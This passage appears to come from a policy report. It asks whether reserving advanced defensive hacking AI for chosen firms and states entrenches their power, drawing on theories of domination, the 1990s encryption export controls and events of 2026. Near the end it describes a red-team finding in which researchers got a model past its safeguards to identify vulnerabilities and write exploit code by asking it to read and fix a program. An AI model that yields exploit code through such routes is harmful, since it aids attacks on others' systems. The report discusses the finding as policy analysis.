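Unused power can change how people behave. A researcher who needs the developer's approval next year might soften a report about flaws in its products, and a record of refusals wouldn't show this. The philosopher Victoria Costa similarly argues that if domination required actual interference, women who avoid a man's interference by ingratiating themselves with him wouldn't count as dominated.

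The main objection is that this makes domination too common. A strong neighbour could hit you, and a nurse could harm a patient. If the capacity to interfere were enough, nearly everyone would dominate someone, and the word would no longer identify an injustice. One reply is that only the capacity to interfere without being punished counts. Where abuse is illegal, the nurse can still harm the patient, but risks punishment. Another reply is that domination depends on how hard it is to leave. Frank Lovett, another neorepublican, argued that a worker who can easily find an equally good job probably depends too little on the present employer to be dominated.

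Both replies apply to restricted AI. A gatekeeper, whoever decides who gets restricted access, dominates less if it faces consequences for unfair refusals or if rejected applicants can go elsewhere. But several gatekeepers may not be enough. Labour republicans argued that workers who had to accept some employer were unfree even before any particular employer had power over them. A security firm that can apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is in a similar, though much milder, position if all three require approval for the same work.

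Philosophers also disagree about what would make a gatekeeper's power acceptable. Lovett argues that public and reliably enforced rules can reduce domination, even if the people subject to them had no part in writing them, but that a powerful party can't reduce it by regulating itself. Pettit thinks those people need some control over the power. On either view, access criteria that a developer can rewrite at will offer little protection. Criteria that an independent court enforces might satisfy Lovett, but Pettit would also want the people denied access to have a say in them.

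### Losses, head starts and intentions

Power concentration is a rise in the share of power that a few actors hold. This can happen even if nobody becomes worse off. Suppose a hospital and a bank each have 100 unrepaired flaws. The hospital uses public tools to cut that number to 60, while the bank uses a restricted model to cut it to 5. The hospital is safer than before but has fallen behind the bank. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar imagined a larger version of this, in which AI made some companies the equivalent of ten or a hundred times larger while others, without such systems, stayed the same size.

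A relative loss matters more when the parties are in conflict or competition. The hospital's patients care mainly that it has 60 flaws instead of 100. But if attackers give up on the bank and turn to the hospital, the hospital becomes worse off in absolute terms too. Relative strength matters almost from the start between two security firms bidding for the same client, or between a state and a dissident trying to avoid it.

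Entrenchment is concentrated power that outlasts its original reason and that outsiders can't easily reverse, which makes it different from a temporary advantage. A security firm with six months of exclusive access to a model might use it to win ten-year contracts, which would remain in force after the model became widely available. Repeated head starts are harder to classify. If the same firms receive every new model six months early, each lead expires but outsiders are always six months behind. That delay matters a lot if outsiders need the newest model to compete, but much less if an older one is good enough for their work.

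Stead and Hobbs list several ways in which AI could entrench power. A leader with loyal AI systems might no longer need officials who could refuse orders. Ordinary people might lose the bargaining power their labour gives them. AI systems could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death. These mechanisms require AI to replace people on a far larger scale than access to a hacking model makes possible. Two others are closer to the present case: a lead in AI that helps its holder extend the lead, and dependence on a technology that has no remaining alternative.

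A company can gain power without seeking it. A developer may give Microsoft early access because repairing Windows protects a huge number of people, and this may strengthen Microsoft's position against smaller competitors as a side effect. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar acknowledges that restricting access to dangerous capabilities could be very good because it could prevent catastrophic misuse, but warns that badly designed restrictions could leave only a few executives or officials with the most powerful systems.

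Intent matters for assigning blame and for predicting what the holders will do next, since someone who wants power will probably resist giving it up. But the holders' motives, good or bad, don't show how large the resulting concentration is. People can also come to defend an advantage they never planned to have.

### How AI safety writers define extreme power concentration

AI safety writers are mostly concerned with concentration of power on a much larger scale than a security firm's market share. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026,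 describes a small group gaining "durable control over the lives of everyone else."

80,000 Hours uses a similarly high threshold, under which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Even seizing the government of a powerful country wouldn't meet this threshold, because no single institution makes all those decisions today, but it could still be an important step towards extreme concentration.

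For comparison, Hadshar's article puts every country's share of world GDP at no more than a quarter and every company's below 1%. The figure for Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, is about 0.6%, which is its revenue divided by world GDP. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from others, while GDP counts only the value each producer adds. A company could therefore grow enormously and still be far from controlling the world economy.

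Ordinary monopolies and dictatorships also face limits that an extreme concentration of power would remove. A company that sold all the world's security software would still have to obey courts and pay taxes, and governments could break it up. A dictatorship that monitored every citizen would have great power within its borders, but a rebellion, a foreign power or the ruler's death could still end it. Longview Philanthropy worries that a global regime built with advanced AI could withstand all three.

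This threshold suits research on the worst outcomes, but it's too high for judging present access programmes. A programme could permanently shut small firms out of a market, or help a government suppress its opponents, and still fall far below it. In the interview, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond its current level, she would worry about moderate power concentration, within roughly the historical range, but not much about the extreme kind. Models have improved greatly since then, so her judgement may not hold for today's systems. But moderate concentration is the more relevant standard for deciding who may use a model to test a company's network.

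Still, these writers describe exclusive access as one way power could become extremely concentrated. Longview lists offensive hacking among the abilities in which AI might surpass human experts, along with military research, persuasion and AI development. A group that alone had all of these abilities would have far more options than one with only a better tool for finding security flaws.

### The entrenchment argument

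The argument that reserving defensive AI entrenches its holders' power has four premises:

1. The reserved capability gives its holders a real advantage.
2. The holders can turn this advantage into further power, such as market share, political influence or control over people.
3. The holders or their allies decide who else gets the capability.
4. Outsiders can't catch up by getting a comparable capability elsewhere, and they can't leave, meaning do without it.

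Reserving advanced defensive AI for states and chosen firms concentrates power only if it gives these holders a real advantage. If they can't convert that advantage into other kinds of power, it remains an advantage in security alone. Outsiders can join against the holders' wishes if someone independent controls entry, and they don't need to join if they have an alternative.

Researchers could test whether the advantage is real by comparing break-ins and repair times at approved organisations with those at similar organisations that use public models. If both groups repair serious flaws equally quickly, the restricted models' higher test scores matter little in practice. The restricted models lead mainly in exploiting flaws, so a team that simulates attacks has more to gain from approval than one that only reviews code.

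Conversion is harder to establish because developers chose many partners that were already powerful. Microsoft was dominant before it joined Project Glasswing, so its dominance afterward isn't evidence that Glasswing caused it. A better test would compare similar firms that narrowly gained or missed approval and check whether the approved ones then won more contracts, raised prices or gained more influence over security rules. For a state, the evidence might be investigations or arrests it couldn't have carried out without access. If competitors and citizens receive most of the benefit through free software updates, that counts against this premise.

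Evidence that the holders control entry would include unexplained refusals, a lack of appeals, and rejections that fall mostly on their competitors or critics. That claim would look weaker if an outside body heard appeals and rejected applicants got in once they had fixed the stated problem. Growth in membership alone wouldn't refute it, because holders that admit thousands of organisations may still be free to expel any one of them.

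The last premise depends partly on the access lag. It is weak if open-weight models keep catching up within about half a year and outsiders can do their work with those models. It becomes stronger if the lag grows or if other institutions start to require the restricted model. For example, an insurer might cover only companies that have tested their networks with the restricted model. Those companies would then need approval to use it, or a supplier that had approval, even if an open-weight model worked equally well.

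A long lag in open models strengthens the case for a long restriction, but it also strengthens the entrenchment argument, because approved organisations have more time to turn their advantage into lasting power.

Counting who has access would not be enough to measure these changes. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how power over AI is distributed, covering the bases, means, scope and degree of that power. Experts would settle its exact contents through a process inspired by the Delphi method, which collects expert judgements over several rounds. The index could help show whose power had grown, but not whether restricted access had caused the growth.

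### Four comparison cases

Governments and companies reserve many things for particular groups without entrenching anyone's power. The table applies the four premises to police weapons, nuclear weapons, early vaccine doses, and a hypothetical six-month head start with defensive AI. The judgements are rough and would vary from country to country.

| Case | Real advantage? | Convertible into further power? | Do holders control entry? | Are outsiders unable to catch up or leave? |
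|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police weapons | Yes | Yes, unless courts and elected officials prevent it | Yes, if the state counts as the holder | Mostly |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Early vaccine doses for health workers | Yes, for a time | Hardly | No | No, once supply grows |
| Six-month AI head start for hospitals and power companies | Yes, if they have staff to use it | Hardly | No, the developer does | No, if access opens on schedule |

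Police weapons can meet all four premises. Where the law bars civilians from owning comparable weapons, a citizen can't catch up with the police, and emigrating is expensive. But in a functioning democracy, voters can elect a government that disarms the police, and courts can punish officers who misuse their weapons. The reason for arming the police, to stop violent people, also persists. The arrangement may therefore last for centuries without being entrenched in the sense defined above.

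If a ruler then dismisses the judges and cancels elections, the police have the same weapons as before, but no one outside can now control their use, and they help keep the ruler in power. Exclusive possession therefore can't prove entrenchment by itself. As the police case shows, there is also a gap in the four-premise argument. People who can't catch up or leave may still be able to vote, sue or change the law, so the argument succeeds only if those remedies fail too.

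Nuclear weapons come closer to entrenching power between countries, because no world electorate can vote to disarm the states that have them. They give those states strong protection against invasion but are much less useful for winning a trade dispute, since few governments would believe a threat to destroy a city over tariffs. Nuclear states try to keep others from building bombs, but several countries have built them anyway. Others rely on an ally's weapons, which protects them but leaves them dependent on that ally.

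The nuclear case also shows that entrenching power is not always wrong. A lasting imbalance between countries may be unjust and still be safer than every government having a bomb. The same could be true of an AI capability if wide access were dangerous enough. But rivals catch up with restricted models within months, so keeping AI exclusive for decades would require much stronger controls than the present programmes have.

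Early vaccination gives health workers an advantage during an epidemic, but they can't use it to keep other people from being vaccinated. Health authorities decide who is vaccinated next, and the advantage fades as supply grows. Countries that buy up the first doses are a harder case, because they control some of the supply and can reopen their economies earlier. Even if their advantage is temporary, people elsewhere may die while they wait. A head start can therefore do permanent harm without entrenching anyone's power, so showing that a restriction will end isn't enough to justify it.

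Giving hospitals and power companies defensive AI six months early is more like early vaccination than like giving them nuclear weapons. A hospital with fewer software flaws doesn't gain control over its patients or other hospitals, and it can't stop the developer from opening access to everyone else. Its exclusive advantage ends if access opens on a fixed date. If the developer keeps extending the restriction, outsiders still depend on the developer's decisions, but the hospital gains little power.

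The result changes if the early users are security vendors. They can sign long contracts while competitors lack the same tools, so conversion is much more plausible for them than for hospitals. The developer's position is stronger still because it decides who gets access. If hospitals train their staff and build their repair systems around the developer's model during those six months, switching to another may be too expensive even after everyone has access.

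## What the disputes over encryption show

States have tried before to reserve a protective technology for themselves and the firms they trust. Until 2000 the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and in the 1990s it promoted encrypted phones whose calls officials could decrypt. The disputes over these policies, often called the crypto wars, are a useful test of the entrenchment argument because records show who obeyed the controls, who evaded them and what damage they left behind.

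Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. If the method has no mathematical weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of possible keys. Computers of the mid-1990s could search all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in days.

### One browser in two strengths

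Until 1996, US law put most encryption software on the munitions list, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on faster export approval for mass-market products with keys of no more than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version in the US and a 40-bit "export-grade" version abroad. Getting the strong version took extra steps, so many Americans used the weak one too.

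In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez decrypted a Netscape test message encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 workstations. An intelligence agency could presumably do it much faster.

Officials gave two main reasons for the controls. The NSA wanted to keep reading the communications of foreign governments and terrorists, and the police wanted to keep their wiretaps useful. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told a Senate committee in 1997 that uncrackable encryption would let drug lords, spies, terrorists and violent gangs plan crimes with impunity. President Clinton's order of November 1996, which moved control of most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, stated that exports could harm national security even when comparable products were available abroad.

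Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak defaults kept a great deal of ordinary traffic readable. They did little against a careful target such as a spy, who could buy the foreign product.

### PGP and *Bernstein v. United States*

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption for email and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and in 1993 the US Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the export controls didn't cover print. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages to rebuild a newer version of the program.

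Zimmermann argued against controls by saying that "if privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." Under controls, a company that obeys the law sells its customers weak encryption, while a criminal can still download PGP. This argument holds best for determined criminals. Many others are careless, and some buy tools that turn out to be traps. The FBI secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service that sold more than 12,000 devices to criminals and led to over 800 arrests by June 2021. So controls restrict law-abiding people most, but they can also help catch careless criminals.

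Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 to challenge the licensing system. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish it. A federal district court agreed with him that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The panel objected that the rules applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

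The panel was in effect objecting to domination in Pettit's sense, but its ruling never became binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the export rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

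In April 1993, the White House proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise meant to serve both privacy and policing. The administration said that encryption protects individuals and industry but "also can shield criminals and terrorists." The chip would encrypt phone calls with a strong 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Buying the chip was voluntary.

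The system worked in three steps:

1. Two phones agreed on a temporary key for the call.
2. Each chip also sent a block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, which it encrypted with the chip's own permanent key.
3. Police with legal authority used the serial number to request the permanent key from two government agencies. Each agency held half, so neither could unlock a call alone.

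Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way round this in 1994. The receiving chip worked only if the block looked valid, but it checked validity with a number only 16 bits long. That number has 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed by chance. This took about 42 minutes on the device Blaze tested, which is too slow for an ordinary phone call but practical for a stored message. The message would then be strongly encrypted, and the police would recover only nonsense.

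Blaze's method let people who were willing to cheat evade escrow, while the government still held honest users' keys. It didn't let outsiders read anyone's calls. Few members of the public bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

Hal Abelson and ten other computer scientists set out the general case against escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). A company might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee leaves. Governments wanted much more, including fast access to live communications without the user's knowledge. That would require thousands of products and key-holding organisations to work together securely. Each organisation that held keys would add a new risk, because a thief could break in or an employee could abuse the keys, and a single theft could expose many people at once.

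Most of the same group returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), when police again asked for guaranteed access. They added that modern systems often delete keys immediately after use, so that somebody who breaks in later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access would require companies to give up that protection or build a complicated way round it. They also asked which governments would get access to a product that people use worldwide, since China could demand a key if the United States could.

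No country has run key escrow widely enough to measure how often it fails, so the evidence comes mainly from lawful wiretapping, which has a similar weakness. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In November 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone networks and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. These cases make it hard to trust a promise that only the police will use an access system, though they don't prove that every such system will fail.

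### Britain's order to Apple

Police and intelligence agencies still want access. In February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that users worldwide had stored in iCloud. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts backups so that even Apple can't read them. British officials wouldn't confirm the order, but have long argued that they need such powers to investigate terrorism and child abuse.

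Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain rather than build the access, and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued a new order, this time limited to British users.

The dispute resembled Clipper in its aim, but control over the technology had changed. Zimmermann couldn't have taken PGP back from anyone who had a copy, whereas Apple could withdraw a protective feature from new customers in an entire country because they depended on its service.

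### The DES cracker and the end of the controls

In the 1990s banks and many other businesses relied on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher from 1977 with a 56-bit key. Officials maintained that it was still hard to break. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told senators that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 Pentium computers four months.

That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, did it in 56 hours with one machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine used more than 1,800 custom chips to test about 90 billion keys per second, and it found the right key after searching roughly a quarter of the possible keys. The table shows what that speed means for different key lengths, assuming each key takes equally long to test.

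| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

If a nonprofit could build this machine for $250,000, so could a foreign intelligence service or a rich criminal group. The EFF published the design in a book so that others could check the result. Publishing the design made DES less safe for anyone who kept using it, but it also gave organisations a strong reason to stop. The government had already begun looking for a replacement in 1997, and in 2001 it adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose keys have at least 128 bits.

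By then few in industry defended the controls. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review.

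The controls didn't entrench an American monopoly, because outsiders could build or copy the technology, so the last premise of the entrenchment argument failed. But they did delay strong encryption in ordinary products for most of a decade, and the NSA probably learned a lot from the traffic that stayed readable. By the government's own standard, the controls may have succeeded.

### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

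The rules also limited the keys that browsers and websites used to set up a secure connection, usually to 512 bits. A key of this kind is weak at that length because an attacker can break it by solving a mathematical problem, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors, rather than by trying every value, as with the keys in the table.

Many websites kept support for export-grade keys long after the law stopped requiring them. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described an attack called FREAK that used this leftover code. An attacker between a browser and a website changed the browser's request for a normal key into a request for an export-grade one. The website sent a weak key, and a bug made some browsers accept it. The attacker could factor the key in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing, and then read or alter the traffic.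 More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates, including the one for the NSA's public website, still offered the weak keys.

The Logjam attack, which Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), exploited a different method of agreeing on keys. That method depended on a large prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers shared the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation for that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. The attack exposed 7% of the million most popular websites.

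Site operators were partly to blame, since they carelessly left the old ciphers in place for 15 years. But engineers had added those ciphers only because of the export rules, and Americans were as exposed as the foreigners the rules targeted.

Restricted AI models don't plant weaknesses in other people's software in this way. The filter on Fable 5 leaves existing flaws in place but doesn't add any. The danger is closer to the one Abelson and his co-authors identified in key escrow, because a developer that holds details of thousands of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for thieves.

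### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Secrecy can also make people lose trust in a state that says it protects them. In 2000 NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to sign messages and agree on keys. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how each curve began with a "seed", an arbitrary number. A hash function scrambled the seed into a random-looking number, which determined part of the equation. Nobody could choose the equation directly, but somebody who tried enough seeds could find one that produced a secretly weak curve.

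The NSA supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), did not explain where they came from. The best available story was that an NSA employee had hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, then forgotten the exact words. Most researchers trusted the curves anyway. But there was some reason for suspicion, because the NSA had put a backdoor in a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026).

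In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found where the seeds came from in under half an hour. The NSA had generated them in 1997 and 1998 with drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which it started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda rewrote the procedure himself and got the same seeds.

The result limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over Snuffle, and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weakness with about 70 bits of freedom, or roughly 10²¹ choices. Valsorda calculates that the clock method left barely 30 bits, or about a billion choices, even if the agency could have picked any second in those two years. If one curve in 10²¹ had a secret weakness, the agency could expect to find about one such curve with 10²¹ choices, but would have only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding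 one with a billion.

The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Even allowing for this, Valsorda's calculation leaves very little room for a deliberate backdoor.

An internal model at Anthropic, a private company, settled a question that the NSA had left open for 26 years. Only Anthropic had the model, but anyone with a computer could check the answer. Outsiders can still benefit from a private model if its owner publishes the results.

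### The weaknesses withheld in December

Two months later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

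The public first heard about the findings on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", yet the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's standards for them. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a chaotic week in which security experts struggled to judge the danger and cryptocurrencies lost much of their value.

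Outsiders had to guess what was wrong. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reactions, includes two different answers. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, but that RSA, another common method, might be adequate for now. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but couldn't share all the details, and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The NSA's own guidance accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. A small bank deciding what to replace first would get conflicting advice, while a briefed company could plan with better information.

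The case for withholding the methods is strong because publishing a practical attack now could leave many people exposed for years. Developers can fix most software flaws with a patch, but a weakness in the mathematics requires everyone to replace the algorithm. A presidential order from June gives US agencies until 2030 to replace the way their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to complete the full migration. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own migrations by mid-2027.

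Anthropic has published attacks when the danger was lower. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could hardly be a better time for such work, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. In November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack related to the post-quantum standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. It is sensible to publish attacks on unused methods and delay publishing attacks on deployed ones.

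But the government that received the December findings includes the NSA, whose job is partly to break codes and partly to defend against codebreaking. The agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and it could do the same. If the weaknesses allow practical decryption, anyone who knows the method could read other people's messages until those people switch to different encryption. No public evidence shows that the NSA has used the weaknesses this way, or that the attacks are practical. Still, its two jobs conflict, because a delay in switching would help its codebreakers but not its defenders.

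The NSA may also want more control over future findings. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, describes proposals to require US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results, and have companies limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

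Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research instead, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up well over half of the lead it was meant to protect.

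Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that cryptography became strong through decades of open scrutiny. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction between disclosure and research is useful. Delaying publication of an attack gives defenders time, whereas requiring a clearance for the research reduces the number of people who can find the next attack first and would exclude many foreign experts. According to Geo News, some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

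The public can debate policy openly even when some methods stay secret. A committee of the US National Research Council, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. The same is true now of how long the NSA may keep a weakness to itself and who checks that it doesn't exploit the delay.

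### How closely AI resembles encryption

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway wrote in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015) that "cryptography rearranges power". He argued that it can help the weak or the powerful, depending on its design. One of his examples is identity-based encryption, which lets people use an email address as a public key. This is convenient, but a central authority generates everyone's secret keys and could read all their messages, so Rogaway considers key escrow to be built in.

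PGP moved power from eavesdroppers to ordinary users. Its main danger was that it could hide evidence of a crime, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help someone commit one, for instance by breaking into a hospital's network. Governments therefore have a better reason to restrict such a model than they had to restrict PGP. The fact that society survived strong encryption is also weak evidence that it would cope as well with unrestricted hacking tools.

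The DES cracker is a closer match because it attacked other people's secrets to make them replace a weak system. But it exploited one known weakness, short keys, which had an equally well-known remedy. A flaw-finding model can find thousands of different problems, each needing its own repair.

Control over a hosted model is also much stronger than control over copied code. Customs officers couldn't recall copies of PGP, but Anthropic can cut off one customer or all of them, and a US directive briefly cut off access to two of its models in June. This makes restriction more effective against criminals, but it also gives developers and governments more power over honest users than the State Department had over people who already had copies of PGP.

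Open-weight models are more like PGP than closed models are. Once people have downloaded GLM-5.3, nobody can take it back, although running it requires far more expensive hardware than PGP did. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in hacking, so a developer controls each new capability at first, and it later spreads much as PGP did.

Even then, an old copy of a defensive AI model is less useful than an old copy of encryption software. Good encryption from the 1990s could protect a dissident's messages against a superpower for decades. Last year's model may miss flaws that this year's model finds, so a defender who relies on it can fall behind again with every release. Defenders may therefore stay dependent on getting the next model, whereas people with encryption no longer needed the government's permission. This makes the last premise of the entrenchment argument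 more plausible for AI than it was for encryption, at least where attackers also have the newest tools.

The law may also offer less protection. A requirement for clearance before publishing mathematics would be close to the rule Bernstein fought, but a court might not treat access to a hosted model as speech. Bernstein was also able to sue because the State Department had told him he needed a licence. The three AI companies reportedly paused their research at the NSA's request, and when everyone accepts a request, a court has no order to strike down.

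## Who decides which organisations get access

The third premise of the entrenchment argument is that those who hold a reserved capability, or their allies, decide who else gets it. Events in the United States in 2026 tested this premise. In April, a private company chose who could use the strongest hacking model. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had its own list of approved users for that model's successor.

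A developer can invite the partners it wants, a government can approve or veto them, or either can publish criteria and admit every organisation that meets them. These three arrangements differ in which organisations can be turned away, on what grounds, and what a rejected organisation can do about it.

### Invitations from a developer

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes Project Glasswing as invite-only. Meeting Anthropic's stated criteria didn't entitle an organisation to join, and an organisation that Anthropic overlooked received no refusal that it could contest.

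Anthropic had reasons to choose the partners itself, since it knew the model best and no public body had a procedure for choosing them. It also had a commercial interest in the choice, because the partners were potential customers and some were competitors. There is no public evidence that it used invitations to hurt rivals, and Google, which sells competing models, was among the first partners.

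The government tried to influence which organisations got access before it had any formal process for doing so. AI Law Wiki, citing Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, dates the first known objection to 30 April, when the Trump administration told Anthropic it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations. Anthropic still went ahead with a larger expansion in June.

### The executive order of 2 June

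President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process for what it calls covered frontier models:

1. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability.
2. A developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
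3. The developer may work with the government to select those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), while some industry officials wanted 14.

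The order doesn't define "trusted partner" or set criteria for choosing one. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". This is a reason to expect broad membership, but the order doesn't give these organisations a right to join.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about how far the order binds developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order encourages early access but doesn't require it. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, warns that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and the tier of trusted partners. The White House says in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

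Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, so the order creates no new power to demand a licence. Officials can still use the powers they already have, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Section 5(c) adds that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company that thought officials were running a disguised licensing scheme couldn't sue them for breaching the order.

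### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later the government used one of those existing powers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models.

Under US export controls, giving a foreign national controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. The directive therefore covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

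In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way round the model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

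Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, gave more details. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

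The administration puts more weight on how Anthropic behaved. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), officials said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted after Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can be right that a flaw is minor and still handle the warning badly. But outsiders could not judge the government's case, because the government published no findings to compare with Anthropic's tests.

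### Lists of approved users

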